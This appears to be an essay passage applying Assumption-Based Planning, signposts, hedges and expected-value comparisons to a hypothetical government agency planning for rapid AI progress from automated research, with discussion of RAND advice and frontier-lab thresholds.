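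For the assumption about long-range weapons, a signpost would be a rival demonstrating technology that could defeat precision or stealth weapons. New weapons take a fairly predictable time to get from demonstration to use, so the Army could also estimate roughly how long it had. The shaping action was to spend enough on research to stay ahead of such technology. To find hedges, officers and analysts spent three days at a workshop imagining worlds in which an assumption had already failed. In one, the United Nations had taken over America's role as the world's policeman, and the participants redesigned the Army around a small combat force and a large reserve for work at home.

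Dewar and colleagues also describe a case at Shell. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field, off Norway, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. High prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of Europe's gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined the Soviet Union opening up to the West, and they listed people who might lead the change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. By then Shell had hedged by working to cut the platform's cost and refusing to pay high prices for other oil companies. When the oil price collapsed, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario planning and may have chosen a flattering example.

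Intelligence analysts use a shorter version of the first two steps, called the key assumptions check. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends such techniques to guard against incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. Analysts write down their current conclusion, list every premise behind it, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold. *A Tradecraft Primer* uses the example of the 2002 sniper attacks in the Washington area. Investigators narrowed their picture of the suspect too early, and for weeks the public watched for a white van while the two killers drove a blue car. Unlike the last three steps of Assumption-Based Planning, the check doesn't tell analysts what to do about a doubtful premise.

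### The five steps and automated research

An imaginary government agency has a five-year plan to hire experts, open a secure laboratory for testing AI models in 2030, and write rules for advanced AI in 2031. The plan never mentions automated research, but it assumes that AI will keep improving at roughly its current pace. This assumption is load-bearing because, if it fails, the rules might arrive after superintelligence. It is also vulnerable because METR has found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace.

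The agency's plan would fail if AI 2027's keystone assumption were true and automated research sped up AI progress enormously. So a scenario can be useful even to planners who think it is probably wrong, if it shows them an assumption they didn't know they were making.

Good signposts are hard to find here. Dewar and colleagues want them to be unambiguous and hard to fake. The speed of a company's engineers could be a misleading signpost. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. An agency that used the 1.6 as its signpost would think the assumption had failed when it had barely weakened.

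Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three better candidates to track: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The computing data helps in interpreting AI's share of the research. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that allowing for the extra chips Anthropic's researchers probably received cuts AI's share of the speed-up from METR's figure of 80% to under half. An agency that tracked only the pace of progress could not separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips. The agency would also depend on what Anthropic chose to disclose, though the company plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk staff.

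The agency has few shaping actions of its own, but it could press for limits on the chips that companies use for research, a policy that Tadepalli's argument supports. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same labour and a quarter of the chips, progress would run at 0.25^0.45, or about 54%, of its old pace. If the exponent on compute were only 0.2, it would run at about 76% of its old pace. The limit would therefore slow progress most if chips are a serious bottleneck, which is also when a runaway takeoff is least likely.

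Companies could also agree on limits themselves. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AIs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could make its AIs much better researchers without getting any closer to the limit.

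To find hedges, the agency could imagine that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and ask itself what it would wish it had done. RAND has run exercises of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities and playbooks drawn from a scenario called Viral Uplift, including better surveillance for disease outbreaks. Such surveillance would also help in an ordinary epidemic, so it would be worth having even if the scenario never happened.

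The agency can't do everything at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking how soon the assumption might fail, how much warning there would be, and how long each action takes. An action can wait if the warning would leave enough time for it, or if the agency could carry it out quickly even without a warning. Otherwise the agency should consider starting now. The laboratory takes about three years, and research might speed up greatly in 2027, so the laboratory can't wait for a signpost. A draft order that lets the agency borrow staff from other departments might take two weeks, so it can probably wait.

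Hedging can also undermine shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground may prevent an attack and backing away to get a head start may provoke one. A government that wants a treaty to slow AI down, but builds up its own AI programme in case the treaty fails, may frighten the other side into leaving. Dewar and colleagues suggest preparing some hedges in secret or delaying them until the shaping actions have started to fail. Secrecy would be a bad choice for this kind of treaty, because it depends on inspection.

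### A choice that needs only a rough credence

The agency now has three options. Plan A spends the whole budget on emergency measures. Plan B is the original five-year plan. Plan C starts the slowest work now, buys things that would be useful either way, and pays for the ability to speed up. The payoffs are invented and measure how much good each plan does.

| Plan | If automated research speeds up progress | If it doesn't | Expected value at a credence of 0.4 |
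|---|---|---|---|
| A: crash programme | 100 | −20 | 28 |
| B: five-year plan | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| C: flexible plan | 70 | 25 | 43 |

If *p* is the credence that research speeds up progress, the expected values are:

A = 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 20

B = 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 40*p*

C = 70*p* + 25(1 − *p*) = 25 + 45*p*

C beats B when *p* is above 15/85, or about 0.18, and beats A when *p* is below 45/75, or 0.6. Two officials with credences of 0.2 and 0.55 would therefore both choose C, despite disagreeing strongly about AI. If A and B were the only options, the best choice would switch at 0.375, so officials at 0.35 and 0.4 would choose different plans.

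The table also helps in choosing signposts. To raise an agency's credence from 0.4 to above 0.6, evidence has to be more than 2.25 times as likely if research is speeding up as if it isn't. A signpost that is 60% likely in the first case and 30% likely in the second would raise the credence only to 0.57, so by itself it couldn't change the decision. If the agency could learn the truth before choosing, its expected payoff would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. That is 21 more than plan C's expected payoff, so monitoring could be worth at most 21.

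A compromise isn't always best. If plan C's payoffs were 40 and 10 instead of 70 and 25, its expected payoff at a credence of 0.4 would be 22, less than that of either A or B, and it would not be the best plan at any other credence either. Officials often like compromises because they offend nobody, so the agency should check that its flexible plan does well in both columns.

Robust decision making, another method associated with RAND, applies this kind of comparison to far more futures. Analysts simulate how each plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of them, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it. They often compare plans by regret, which is how far a plan's payoff falls short of the best plan's in the future that occurs. In the table, the largest regret is 60 for A, 100 for B and 30 for C, so C does best by this measure, which requires no credences. RAND's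 *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes a study that used the method to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. But the analysts still choose which futures to simulate, so a premise that all the futures share can mislead them as easily as it misleads forecasters.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the US government try to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making the AI industry more resilient, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They offer this as an alternative to trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

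### Hedges that need the same warning

Plan C's payoff is 70 only if the agency has time to speed up. If the warning comes too late, the payoff might be only 20. If *q* is the chance of enough warning when research does speed up, plan C is worth 23 + 20*q* at a credence of 0.4, which beats A's 28 only if *q* is above 25%. If there is never enough warning, C is worth 23, less than either of the other plans.

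The individual hedges have the same weakness. Suppose the agency has a draft emergency law, a list of experts to call on, and an option to rent extra testing space. There is a 60% chance of six months' warning. Each hedge has a 90% chance of working with that much warning and a 10% chance without it, or 58% overall. If the hedges were independent, all three would fail together 7% of the time. But like the reactor's pumps, they share a cause of failure. Because they all depend on the warning, they fail together 29% of the time.

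A fourth hedge that also depends on a warning would cut the 29% risk only to 26%. Replacing the third hedge with one that needs no warning would cut it to 16.5%, even if the replacement worked only half the time. An agency would therefore do better to finish a mediocre hedge now, such as a small testing team that already has access to companies' models, than to plan another excellent one that would start only after a warning.

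Assumption-Based Planning can miss this problem. A set of 23 assumptions can fail in more than eight million combinations, so Dewar and colleagues recommend considering one failure at a time, and a combination only when its effects clearly need special attention. That is sensible for most assumptions. But only the hedges need a long warning, not the original plan, so this need may never get onto the list of assumptions. The agency could find it by treating its hedges as a new plan and repeating the first two steps.

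### RAND's advice for AI planners

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those nobody has prepared for. Defence planners already do this for a war over Taiwan, even if they think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to choose triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AIs completing weeks-long software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

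When a planner acts should depend on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should take effect as soon as a company's AI shows a dangerous ability, before the AI is released, and should be designed for the shorter plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided the government has already built the systems to deliver it.

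Choosing scenarios this way could let frightening ones crowd out likelier ones. Requiring a scenario to be "plausible" rules out little, and almost any story about superintelligence is consequential and demanding. Sarma and colleagues recognise that an argument from catastrophic stakes can justify nearly any amount of spending on precautions. They also point out that the harm from bad precautions, such as rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. The misuse of RCP8.5 as the expected future gives this worry some support.

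They favour actions that are useful across many scenarios, and argue that preparing for hard cases often produces tools that work in easier ones. Expert staff and disease surveillance are useful in this way, but plan A is not, because it loses 20 if research doesn't speed up. Planners can limit the crowding by asking how much of the loss an early start would prevent, as in the first table. On those numbers, the takeoff gets less weight than the hacking, even though its stakes are ten times as high.

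The other objection is that a trigger may come too late, and Anthropic has provided a test of this. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and METR suspected that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor was already above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold.

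If METR's suspicion was right, the announcement came almost four months after the threshold was crossed. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives four months after a superhuman AI researcher. Even a careful company with excellent data might therefore recognise such a milestone only when the takeoff was nearly over. Anthropic did improve on an ordinary trigger, though, because it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model probably didn't meet the threshold.

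Sarma and colleagues partly concede the objection. They warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, the most important decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available, and many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. But they advise against trip wires that trigger automatic responses. AIs have passed professional exams and saturated one difficult benchmark after another without any single result changing policy much, and people argue about what each milestone means when it is reached.

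That caution makes sense for drastic measures such as shutting down data centres, where a false alarm would do serious harm. It makes less sense for small steps that the agency can reverse, such as moving staff to a new team, requesting a briefing or starting daily monitoring. The agency could agree on these steps in advance and take them automatically, at a threshold low enough to produce some false alarms. It could then spend the weeks after a real alarm on the decisions that need debate. If takeoff took only ten weeks, the fast end of the range that Kokotajlo and his colleagues consider plausible, the agency would have to rely almost entirely on work it had already finished.
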